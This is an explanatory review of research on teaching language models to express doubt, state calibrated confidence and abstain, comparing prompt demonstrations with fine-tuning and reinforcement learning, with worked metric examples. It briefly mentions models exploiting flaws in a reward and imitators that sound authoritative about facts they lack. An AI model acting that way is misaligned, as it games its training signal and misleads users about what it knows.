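# Teaching language models to doubt and check themselves: demonstrations compared with training

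## What the habits are and the ways of teaching them

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far and the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, determine each token. Nothing in this procedure makes the model mark which claims are uncertain, so it can state a wrong date as flatly as a right one. Since about 2022, a growing body of research has tried to give models epistemic habits, meaning regular ways of handling their own uncertainty. A model may voice doubt while reasoning ("Wait, is that correct?"), attach a confidence to its answer, decline to answer, or recheck its earlier work.

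Researchers can instil such a habit by putting examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. They can also train the model, which changes its weights, using either examples to copy or rewards for good results. The model may acquire a way of speaking or an ability to tell when an answer is likely to be wrong. In the research so far, examples have taught the way of speaking easily but the ability much less reliably. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, found that 800 training samples were enough to instil expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning, or to suppress them. Most of the difficulty lies in getting the model to express doubt where it has made a mistake.

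### Words, timing and effect

An epistemic habit has three parts, and a model can have one without the others. The first is wording, which includes hedges, confidence figures and phrases like "let me check". The second is timing, meaning whether the model uses those words on the answers that are wrong. The third is effect, meaning whether the model then fixes the error or withholds the answer instead of continuing to the same conclusion.

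Psychologists draw similar distinctions for people. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models assess and regulate their own processing, separates monitoring (judging how a task is going) from control (acting on that judgement). A model needs monitoring to doubt or check itself at the right time, and control for the doubt or check to affect what it does next. It can produce the words without either.

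Words are also the easiest part of these habits to count. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) divides the number of hedges in a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, by the number of checking phrases plus one. A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 6/(2+1) = 2, and higher scores went with greater uncertainty in all 21 of the paper's runs. But a count of hedges alone can miss what matters most, which is whether the model hedges on the answers it gets wrong. Two models could each answer 100 questions, get 70 right and hedge on 30, yet one might hedge on all of its wrong answers and the other on none of them.

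| | Hedged, right | Hedged, wrong | Unhedged, right | Unhedged, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hedger | 21 | 9 | 49 | 21 |
| Selective hedger | 6 | 24 | 64 | 6 |

The random hedger's answers are 70% right whether or not they are hedged, so a reader who throws out the hedged ones is left with answers that are no more accurate. The selective hedger's hedged answers are only 20% right and its unhedged ones about 91% right, so a reader can rely on the unhedged ones and check the rest. Judged by tone alone, the two hedgers would seem equally modest. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) sorts answers in the same way, by whether they are right and whether they express doubt. A hedged right answer is a false alarm, and an unhedged wrong answer is a silent failure. The random hedger has 21 of each, and the selective hedger has 6 of each.

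Real models fall between the two, and closer to the random one than a user might hope. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once without its key referent ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). Raters then coded the hedges that the models had produced unasked. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information. But the models hedged on only 24.7% of their wrong answers, against 11.1% of their right ones. Removing the referent forces any model that answers to guess, yet the models hedged on wrong answers only slightly more often without it (27.3%) than with it (22.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have led the models to leave out some hedges.

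Doubt inside reasoning traces is imprecise too. Kim and colleagues studied cases where a model questioned an earlier step when no error had yet come to light. On average across four reasoning models, GPT-5 judged that only about 24% of these doubts fell on reasoning that had gone wrong. This low rate is less of a problem than it seems, because a needless check only adds some text, which does less harm than a wrong answer caused by an unnoticed error. A model that doubts only when it sees an obvious contradiction will also miss every error that doesn't produce one.

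Training can greatly change how often a model corrects itself while roughly preserving its tendency to do so more when it is wrong. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) compares a teacher model, which corrected itself 0.28 times per response, with two student models, which did so 0.83 and 0.15 times. The difference between the students probably came from their training text. The first student's examples contained asides about the known correct diagnosis ("wait—the ground truth says X, but..."), which the researchers had removed from the second student's examples. All three models corrected themselves more often when they were wrong, although for the second student that tendency could be noise.

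To measure effect, an experimenter has to let the model act on its doubt. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, asked 20 models after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it, then subtracted the withdrawal rate on right answers from the rate on wrong ones. If hedges counted as withdrawals, the random hedger above would score zero and the selective one about 71 percentage points (80% minus 9%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 39.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all its answers and scored −1.0. The oddest case was DeepSeek R1, which withdrew 91–99% of its answers on the five main tasks even though it got every scored answer right on four of them, so its withdrawals were not timed to its errors.

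Cacioli interprets blanket confidence as monitoring without control, meaning that the model detects that it may be wrong but does not act on it. A model with no monitoring would produce the same figures, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Intervening inside the model can provide more evidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence does guide whether a model abstains on factual recall questions, but leaves open whether the same control operates across a long chain of reasoning. A result from Kim and colleagues hints that it might, since inserting a bare expression of doubt rescued some failed attempts.

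### Measuring confidence and abstention

A stated confidence is a probability or confidence word that a model writes about its own answer. It allows finer measurement than a hedge. The basic requirement is calibration, which *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) defines as follows: the answers to which a model assigns probability *p* should be right with frequency *p*. If a model gives 50 answers with 80% confidence, 40 of them should be right.

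To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It states 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 48 are right, and 50% confidence in the other 40, of which 22 are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

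Here the first group has 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the second has 50% confidence and 55% accuracy, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, where 0 is perfect.

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *z*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j (c_j - z_j)^2$$

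A right answer stated with 90% confidence adds a penalty of 0.01, a wrong one at 90% adds 0.81, and any answer at 50% adds 0.25. The penalties for the 100 answers total 20.2, for an average score of 0.202, where lower is better. A model scores better on average when it states its real chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, its expected penalty is 0.24 when it states 60% and 0.33 when it states 90%.

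AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet is won, with a tie counting as half a win. The 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 pairs. The bet is won on 864 of them and tied on 972, so AUROC is (864 + 486)/2,100, or about 0.64, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

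If the same model instead states 70% confidence in every answer, its ECE falls to zero, because it is right 70% of the time, while its AUROC drops to 0.5 and its Brier score worsens slightly to 0.21. This version has the better ECE even though its stated confidence no longer helps separate right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to report AUROC beside the calibration measures. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether they match the model's accuracy. If every confidence in the original case were 30 points lower, AUROC would still be 0.64, but readers could no longer take the figures at face value. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts this against AUROC for practical deployment. AUROC is still the better measure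 of whether a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Scored on their hedges alone, the random hedger has an AUROC of 0.5 and the selective one 0.86. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested scored 0.56.

The gap between the two properties also appears in real data. The Brier score equals a calibration penalty minus a term called resolution, plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy; in the small case the sum is 0.007 − 0.015 + 0.21 = 0.202. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's stated confidence with signals from behavioural consensus and from its internal activity. The three had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to separate statistically, but behavioural consensus had more than double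 the resolution of stated confidence. This comparison is rough because the pooled figures cover different questions for each signal.

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that researchers often report ranking results, such as AUROC, as calibration. Of the 146 papers in their survey that tried to predict correctness, 81 reported only ranking measures. To interpret a claim that a training method "improves calibration", readers therefore need to know which measure improved.

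*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) uses Yule's Y to measure how well a model's strengthening phrases ("I am sure") and weakening phrases ("it might be") match whether its answers are right. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every strengthener falls on a right answer and every weakener on a wrong one. If unhedged answers are counted as strengthened, the random hedger scores 0 and the selective hedger about 0.73. Six commercial models answered identical trivia questions under different role-plays, such as an employee impressing a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Their use of these phrases ranged from near-perfect to the reverse of what a reader would want, so when a model hedges can depend on the conversation as well as the question.

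Abstention needs its own bookkeeping, because an answer that the model never gave cannot be right or wrong. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as the refusal to answer a query, with hedged half-answers as a partial form. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions have no answer. On the 80 answerable ones a model gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. On the other 20 it abstains 15 times and invents 5 answers. The standard measures then come out as follows:

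- Coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 75%.
- Reliable accuracy, the share of given answers that are right, is 60 out of 75, or 80%.
- Abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, is 15 out of 25, or 60%.
- Abstention recall is 15 out of 30, or 50%, because Wen and colleagues count every wrong answer as a missed occasion to abstain.

A model that refused everything would reach 100% recall, with 20% precision and no coverage.

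### What each way of teaching changes

Ulmer and colleagues collected 53 publications on how language models express uncertainty in words. They found that 78% relied on prompting and 14% on fine-tuning with examples, while only a few recent ones trained models with rewards. The table lists the main methods.

| Route | What the model sees | What changes | What remains once the prompt is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
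| In-context demonstration | Worked examples in the prompt | Only the text it continues from | Nothing |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Inputs paired with outputs to reproduce | The weights | The habit in the examples, so far as the model picked it up |
| Trace distillation | Reasoning traces that a teacher model wrote | The weights | The teacher's way of reasoning on paper |
| On-policy distillation | Its own text, with a teacher's token probabilities | The weights | A correction to the model's own way of continuing |
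| Context distillation | Inputs without the prompt, and targets produced with it | The weights | The behaviour that the prompt used to bring about |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Its own attempts and a reward for each | The weights | Whatever behaviour earned reward |

The simplest way to teach a habit is to put examples of it in the prompt, as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3. Their prompt lists arithmetic questions, each with GPT-3's answer and a confidence figure, and ends with a new question and answer for which GPT-3 fills in the confidence. In one example, GPT-3 correctly gives 51 as 7 less than 58, and the confidence is 44% because that is how often it got questions of that type right. Fifty such examples brought GPT-3 close to a fine-tuned version, but they don't change the model itself, so each new session needs them again.

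SFT turns the same kind of example into a training target. It adjusts the model's weights to make each token in the example more likely, by minimising −Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎), where *x* is the input, *y*ₜ the example's token at position *t*, *y*₍<ₜ₎ the tokens before it and π the probability the model assigns. This objective has no term for whether a doubt was warranted, so the model gets the same credit for reproducing a "Wait" that catches an error as for one that serves no purpose. The model can learn when to doubt only if the doubts in the examples follow a pattern that it can recognise in its own work.

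Trace distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's written-out reasoning, including its false starts and checks. This is both demonstration and training, because the student copies examples and its weights change as it does so, which means the two can't be simply contrasted here. A better comparison is between showing a model examples in context, training it to imitate examples, and training it with rewards for results.

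Trace distillation also has a built-in mismatch, which *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) describes for agents that work in a command line. The teacher demonstrates checking on its own attempts, but the student must later check its own, which may be worse and may fail in other ways. To address this, the paper has the student write the first solution and the teacher check and repair it.

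On-policy distillation carries this idea down to single tokens. The student writes a response, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at each point along the way, including points just after the student has gone wrong. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give a common form of the training signal for the token the student chose:

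$$r_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

Suppose the student makes a slip and continues with "Therefore", a word to which it gave 80% probability and the teacher only 10%. The signal is log(0.1/0.8), about −2.1, and training makes "Therefore" less likely at that point without specifying what should replace it. According to Song and Zheng, the update raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. If the student almost never writes "Wait", the update therefore does very little to encourage it, however much the teacher favours it. Training the student on the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary avoids this problem. The teacher must also be reliable after a slip, and Song and Zheng warn that a capable teacher can mislead the student there.

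Context distillation can work without a separate teacher model. The same model first responds with a helpful prompt, such as an instruction to flag doubtful claims, and is then trained to behave the same way without the prompt. Song and Zheng describe a similar method in which one copy of the model receives a solution, a demonstration or feedback, and another copy without that information is trained to match the first copy's predictions.

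In RL, the model learns from rewards for its own attempts rather than from examples to copy. Training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely, so it can strengthen only what the model already produces at least occasionally, and the result depends on what the reward measures. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the reward favours guessing. A reward based on the Brier score changes this by penalising confident errors more than hesitant ones. Lin and colleagues considered RL with such a score more principled and more flexible than their own fine-tuning, but they chose fine-tuning because OpenAI's interface made it easier and because it was an interesting test of how far the habit would generalise.

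## The argument that imitation copies style and not competence

A base model has only been pretrained to predict text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, which the papers discussed here call alignment. In 2023 several researchers argued that this training mostly changes a model's style. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If this also holds for epistemic habits, examples can teach a model how to express doubt but not when doubt is warranted.

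To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without RL. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's responses as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

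These results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, since 1,000 examples might also teach something new. Raters chose the response they preferred, so the results reflect style as well as accuracy. LIMA's refusals are more relevant to whether a model learns when to use a behaviour. Only 13 training examples showed the model partly or fully declining a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit. It had learned how to refuse from a few examples, but was less reliable at recognising which requests to refuse.

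### What the imitators of ChatGPT picked up

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured style and competence separately. At the time, many groups were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reporting that they nearly matched it. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators with ChatGPT in a blind test on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the best imitator's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

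Benchmarks gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the shared conversations, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. The training also did not improve the models on a broad multiple-choice exam or on coding problems. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data did not.

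Meanwhile, the imitators came to match ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%, about as often as a second sample from ChatGPT (83%). Confidence was among the quickest traits to transfer, but the imitators did not acquire the knowledge that partly justified it in ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's outputs authoritative in tone, and 99% after only 20 million tokens of imitation training.

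The drop on Natural Questions probably overstates the damage. The benchmark gives credit only for an exact match, so it penalises a chatty answer even when the fact in it is right, and Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training conflicted with the benchmarks. Imitation also worked much better when it targeted a narrow task. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter model on ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 questions in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from learning to answer in a few words, but it rules out the strongest version of the claim, that imitation can never improve measured accuracy.

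Later distillation has weakened the claim further. The earlier students copied ChatGPT conversations, which mostly contained finished answers, but later ones learned from reasoning traces, which also contain working that a student can reuse on new problems. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what alignment adds is confined to a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may involve more than style. The 2023 result therefore holds best for knowledge that the student lacks and the examples don't supply.

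### Why copied doubt follows the demonstrator's knowledge

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument about doubt in a 2023 talk on truthfulness, which The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised. He called training on examples "behavior cloning". Suppose an example pairs the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" with the answer "Solo". If the model has already learned this fact, the example trains it to state facts it has learned. Otherwise, the example trains it to make up confident answers, even though "Solo" is correct. The opposite problem arises when the example answer is "I don't know" but the model has learned the fact, because this trains it to withhold what it has learned.

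Suppose a demonstrator answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and says "I don't know" to the other 20. A student knows the answers to 50, all of them among the demonstrator's 80. If it copies the demonstrator's behaviour question by question, it answers the 50 it knows, guesses confidently on 30 and abstains on 20. All 20 abstentions are warranted, but it should have abstained on all 50 questions whose answers it doesn't know. The table adds a student that knows more than the demonstrator (the same 80 answers and 10 others) and one that decides whether to answer based on its own knowledge.

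| | Known answers given | Confident guesses | Warranted "I don't know" | Needless "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student knows 50, copies the demonstrator | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Student knows 90, copies the demonstrator | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Student knows 50, follows its own knowledge | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

On new questions, the student must rely on whatever pattern it found in the examples. Its own knowledge partly predicts when the demonstrator would abstain. In the first case, the demonstrator answered every question the student knew and abstained on 20 of the 50 the student didn't know. If the student has no other clue, SFT pushes it towards those frequencies, so it will answer everything it knows and still guess on about 60% of what it doesn't. More examples from the same demonstrator only bring it closer to that 60%.

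Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already put the point in terms of probability. Let *h* be what the demonstrator knows and the student doesn't, and *x* the text to imitate. The student's best imitation is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

This means picking a value of *h* at random, according to the student's own beliefs, and then writing as though it were known. Suppose the demonstrator knows that a bridge opened in 1932, while the student gives 1932 a 40% chance and 1933 a 60% chance. A student that imitates well states "1932" in 40% of attempts and "1933" in the rest. It doesn't write "1932 or 1933, I'm not sure", because the demonstrator had no reason to. The student's uncertainty shows only in the spread of its answers over many attempts, and a user normally sees only one of them.

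Gao also applied the argument to base models that are only prompted, because pretraining is imitation of people who knew things the model doesn't. The same difference in knowledge arises whenever a teacher model sees a document or solution that its student will not have.

Schulman predicted the same problem for small models trained on ChatGPT's outputs, because they know less than ChatGPT does. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained this case and limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. Goldberg expected a student of GPT to make up answers when GPT knew the facts and the student did not, and to abstain on some questions whose answers it knew because GPT had abstained. When the answer should come from a text in the prompt, as in a summary, imitation works well because demonstrator and student have the same information.

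This limit helps explain why some refusals are easier to copy than others. Whether a request is harmful depends mainly on the request, which the student can read. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitators picked up ChatGPT's way of avoiding toxic content. But the student should say "I don't know" only when it lacks the knowledge to answer, and the text it copies doesn't show what it knows.

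Readers objected to the argument as soon as Goldberg posted it. One pointed to OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT paper, in which models trained on examples hallucinated less than base models and less than models trained with RL on human feedback. But that measurement covered tasks such as summarisation, where the facts should come from the prompt and Goldberg expects imitation to work. Another reader argued that fine-tuning all of a model's weights can teach it the fact itself, so that "Solo" is no longer a guess. Goldberg had already acknowledged that the model may simply memorise the question and its answer. This is harmless, but it doesn't help with questions outside the training set, where a habit of answering whether or not the model knows the answer would do damage.

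Schulman's remedy was to use both kinds of training. Examples teach the model how to express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, and RL teaches it when to do so. Goldberg likewise suggested starting with examples, since RL can't reward an "I don't know" that the model never writes. The reward for a wrong answer must then be lower than the reward for an abstention. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right.

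The remedy depends on a sound reward. Gao warned that a model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward, and Schulman conceded that RL from human feedback rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right", which is also how the imitators impressed their raters. Researchers can also remove the mismatch without RL by keeping the examples and labeling them according to the student's own accuracy.

### Whether a prompt can do the work of training

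If alignment changes only a model's style, a prompt that demonstrates the right style should be enough to produce it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) first measured how much alignment changes a model's choice of words. An aligned model wrote a response, and the study checked how highly the base model ranked the same token at each position. On average, the aligned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Facts mostly appeared where the two models agreed, while the tokens that alignment changed most were words like "However", "sorry", "cannot" and "Remember", some of which express caution.

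The base model and the aligned model can agree on most tokens and still differ in an important way, because the base model was continuing text that the aligned model had already started well, and a single token can determine whether an answer is right.

The same researchers then built a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all. Each example opens by engaging with the question, sets out its points in order and ends with a short summary. They used GPT models to score responses from 1 to 5. With this prompt, the Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 also scored slightly higher than its tuned counterpart (4.74 to 4.67), but the 7-billion-parameter one scored lower (4.33 to 4.47). Lin, Ravichander and colleagues thought coding, mathematics and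 interactive agents might still need training, and they did not recommend the prompt as a general replacement for it.

A wider test showed a larger gap. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran URIAL on nine base models and scored them on MT-Bench, which poses a question and then a follow-up and grades each response out of 10. The tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs. Most of the trouble came in the second turn:

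| Base model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL's examples each show only one exchange, which may explain the weak follow-ups. Adding a second turn to the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. The commercial models had also gone through far more training than three examples could replace, so Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same data, using from 3 to 4,000 examples. With high-quality examples, the two methods did almost equally well on the first turn. On the second, fine-tuning was clearly better, and prompting did worse than the base model alone. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the prompted model was overfitting to the style of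 its examples. An epistemic habit with that weakness would be of little use, since a user is most likely to question a claim in a follow-up.

In the same paper, with the most suitable settings for choosing tokens, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Most of what the prompt seemed to teach was therefore already available without it. But the examples conveyed more than tone. When the prompt contained six good answers, each paired with the wrong question, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13.

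How well prompting works also depends on the base model's ability. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) compared URIAL with tuned models at two sizes on the 5-point scale. At 8 to 9 billion parameters, URIAL averaged 4.06 and the tuned models 4.45. At 1 to 2 billion, the averages were 2.83 and 3.74, so the gap more than doubled. Size may not be the only cause, because about 70% of the widening came from the Llama models, whose tuned versions had also been trained on human preferences. The tuned EuroLLM models had not, and at the smaller size URIAL trailed the tuned EuroLLM model by only 0.32.

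### How much of alignment is superficial

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final layer turns the result into a score for each possible next token. They froze everything in a Llama 2 base model except that final layer, which they trained to match the token probabilities of the aligned version. The altered model can choose different words, but it processes the text as before. They counted whatever it gained this way as superficial.

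The 7-billion-parameter base model gave harmful responses to 66% of dangerous requests. A new final layer alone reduced this to zero, the same as the aligned model. The base model solved 3.7% of school mathematics problems, the altered model with the new layer 14.0%, and the aligned model 23.0%. Averaged over two model sizes, the altered models recovered 58% of alignment's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness.

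One example shows what was missing. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model just added the three prices. The altered model worked through the problem step by step and correctly found $204, $160 and $330, but then wrote "Therefore" and a total of $894. The aligned model's response looked much the same but gave the correct total, $694. The two totals differ by one digit, which would barely affect a count of changed tokens.

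The superficial part is also concentrated at the start of a response. Chen and colleagues found that the base and aligned models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, where the new final layer could remove nearly all of the difference. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels!*, found a similar pattern with examples in the prompt, which strongly affected the first tokens of a response and then became largely redundant. They could delete the examples after ten tokens and let the model finish using internal activations saved while the examples were still in the prompt. An opening phrase can set the tone of a response, but it may do less for doubt about a calculation, which has to arise wherever the error occurs, perhaps hundreds of tokens later.

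In these findings, "superficial" describes two different situations. Sometimes a change of style is enough because the model already has the ability. Llama 2 could multiply before anyone altered its final layer, and laying the problem out in steps let it use that skill, so a shallow change nearly quadrupled its score. In other cases the model lacks the ability its style suggests. Models that imitated ChatGPT sounded authoritative about facts they had not learned, and improving their style could not supply those facts. The response to the doughnut problem shows both situations, because the layout brought out correct multiplication but the "Therefore" introduced a wrong sum.

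Epistemic habits depend on the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Schulman believed that models have some of this ability, at least on simple questions. If so, a few examples might be enough to make them state how confident they are. A researcher can test for the ability before any teaching by checking whether the base model gives higher probability to its right answers than to its wrong ones. If it does, the examples only need to teach the model to put that difference into words. Otherwise, the examples can make the model hedge more often, but it has no basis for choosing which answers to hedge.

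## Examples in the prompt

Lin and colleagues were the first to directly compare examples in the prompt with fine-tuning as ways of teaching a model to state its confidence. They taught GPT-3 both ways, drawing the examples from the same pool of arithmetic questions, and tested how well each method carried over to new kinds of question.

### Fifty examples against fine-tuning

The questions covered 21 arithmetic tasks, from addition to naming a prime below a given number. Lin and colleagues split each task into sub-tasks by the number of digits and how the numbers were written, which made some sub-tasks predictably harder for GPT-3 than others. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each training sub-task, and its success rate became the confidence label for all 100. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that this method produces some bad labels. For example, it might attach low confidence to 10 × 10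 = 100, because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

All the training examples involved addition or subtraction, but neither test set did. The Multiply-divide set contained harder operations, and the Multi-answer set contained questions with many correct answers, such as "any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% across the training tasks and 65% across the Multi-answer tasks, so a model that had only learned which confidence figures were typical in training would state figures far too low for Multi-answer.

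The table gives the scores for fine-tuning and several comparison methods. Squared error is the Brier score, and calibration error is similar to ECE but uses groups of equal size. Both are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer, squared error | Multi-answer, calibration error | Multiply-divide, squared error | Multiply-divide, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
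| Fine-tuned to state a number | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Fine-tuned to state a word | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Probability of the answer's own tokens, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Fine-tuned probability that the answer is "True" | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| The same figure for every answer | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Fine-tuning GPT-3 to state its confidence as a number was clearly best on Multi-answer. On Multiply-divide, it did no better than giving every answer the same confidence figure, and worse than using the probability GPT-3 assigned to its answer. The constant figure had an advantage because GPT-3's accuracy on Multiply-divide was fairly close to its accuracy in training.

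The "words" in the second row were arbitrary names. Lin and colleagues tried a scale from "lowest" to "highest", but "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better. GPT-3 therefore didn't need the ordinary meaning of confidence words, and could learn from the examples alone which name went with which level of success.

The fine-tuned model did depend on the range of labels it had seen, and it seemed to state a figure such as 96% only if that exact figure had appeared in training. When Lin and colleagues trained on Multiply-divide instead, where labels above 50% were rare, the calibration error of the stated numbers on Multi-answer rose to 40.7, slightly worse than the 39.5 from always stating the same figure.

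To test prompting, Lin and colleagues put between 1 and 50 labelled examples before each test question. GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated with the fewest examples and began to improve at 25. With 50, its calibration curves came close to those of the fine-tuned model, which had trained on about 2,700 examples. Lin and colleagues compared the two by these curves and gave no scores for the prompted model.

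The way confidence was measured favoured prompting. The fine-tuned model's confidence was the figure it wrote, but the prompted model's was an average over its five most probable next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If a prompted model gave "90%" a probability of 0.6 and "10%" a probability of 0.4, it would write "90%", but the average would be 58%. Averaging made little difference to the fine-tuned model, whose squared error on Multi-answer went from 22.0 to 21.5. Lin and colleagues found that it mattered more when a model had seen few examples, so the prompted model's written figures would probably have been worse than its curves suggest.

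They also drew a new random set of examples for every question. With a fixed set, GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence in the most recent example, which made its results erratic. A developer who reuses one prompt would face this problem, and the model might also drift away from the examples during a long conversation.

### Whether the examples bring out an existing signal

Lin and colleagues argued that 50 examples can't teach GPT-3 much about arithmetic difficulty, because the examples cover only a tiny fraction of the tasks and number sizes in the tests. More plausibly, GPT-3 already represented features of the questions and answers that relate to whether an answer is right, and the examples showed it which of these features to report.

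Lin and colleagues considered two simpler explanations. One was that GPT-3 was merely putting its token probabilities into words, but its stated confidence carried over to Multi-answer better than those probabilities did, and the two were only moderately correlated on Multiply-divide. The other was that GPT-3 was using a rule of thumb, such as giving lower confidence when the numbers are longer. To test this, they trained a simple statistical model on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. This model's squared error was 29.7 on Multi-answer and 17.7 on Multiply-divide, worse than either version of fine-tuned GPT-3, though the version that stated its confidence in words beat it on Multi-answer by only 0.7.

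For more direct evidence, Lin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether an answer was right from the numerical representation that a related GPT-3 model produced for each question and answer. The probe carried over to the test sets to some degree, with squared errors of 31.2 and 14.0, compared with 34.1 and 15.3 for predicting the same figure every time. The gain was small, and they called this evidence tentative.

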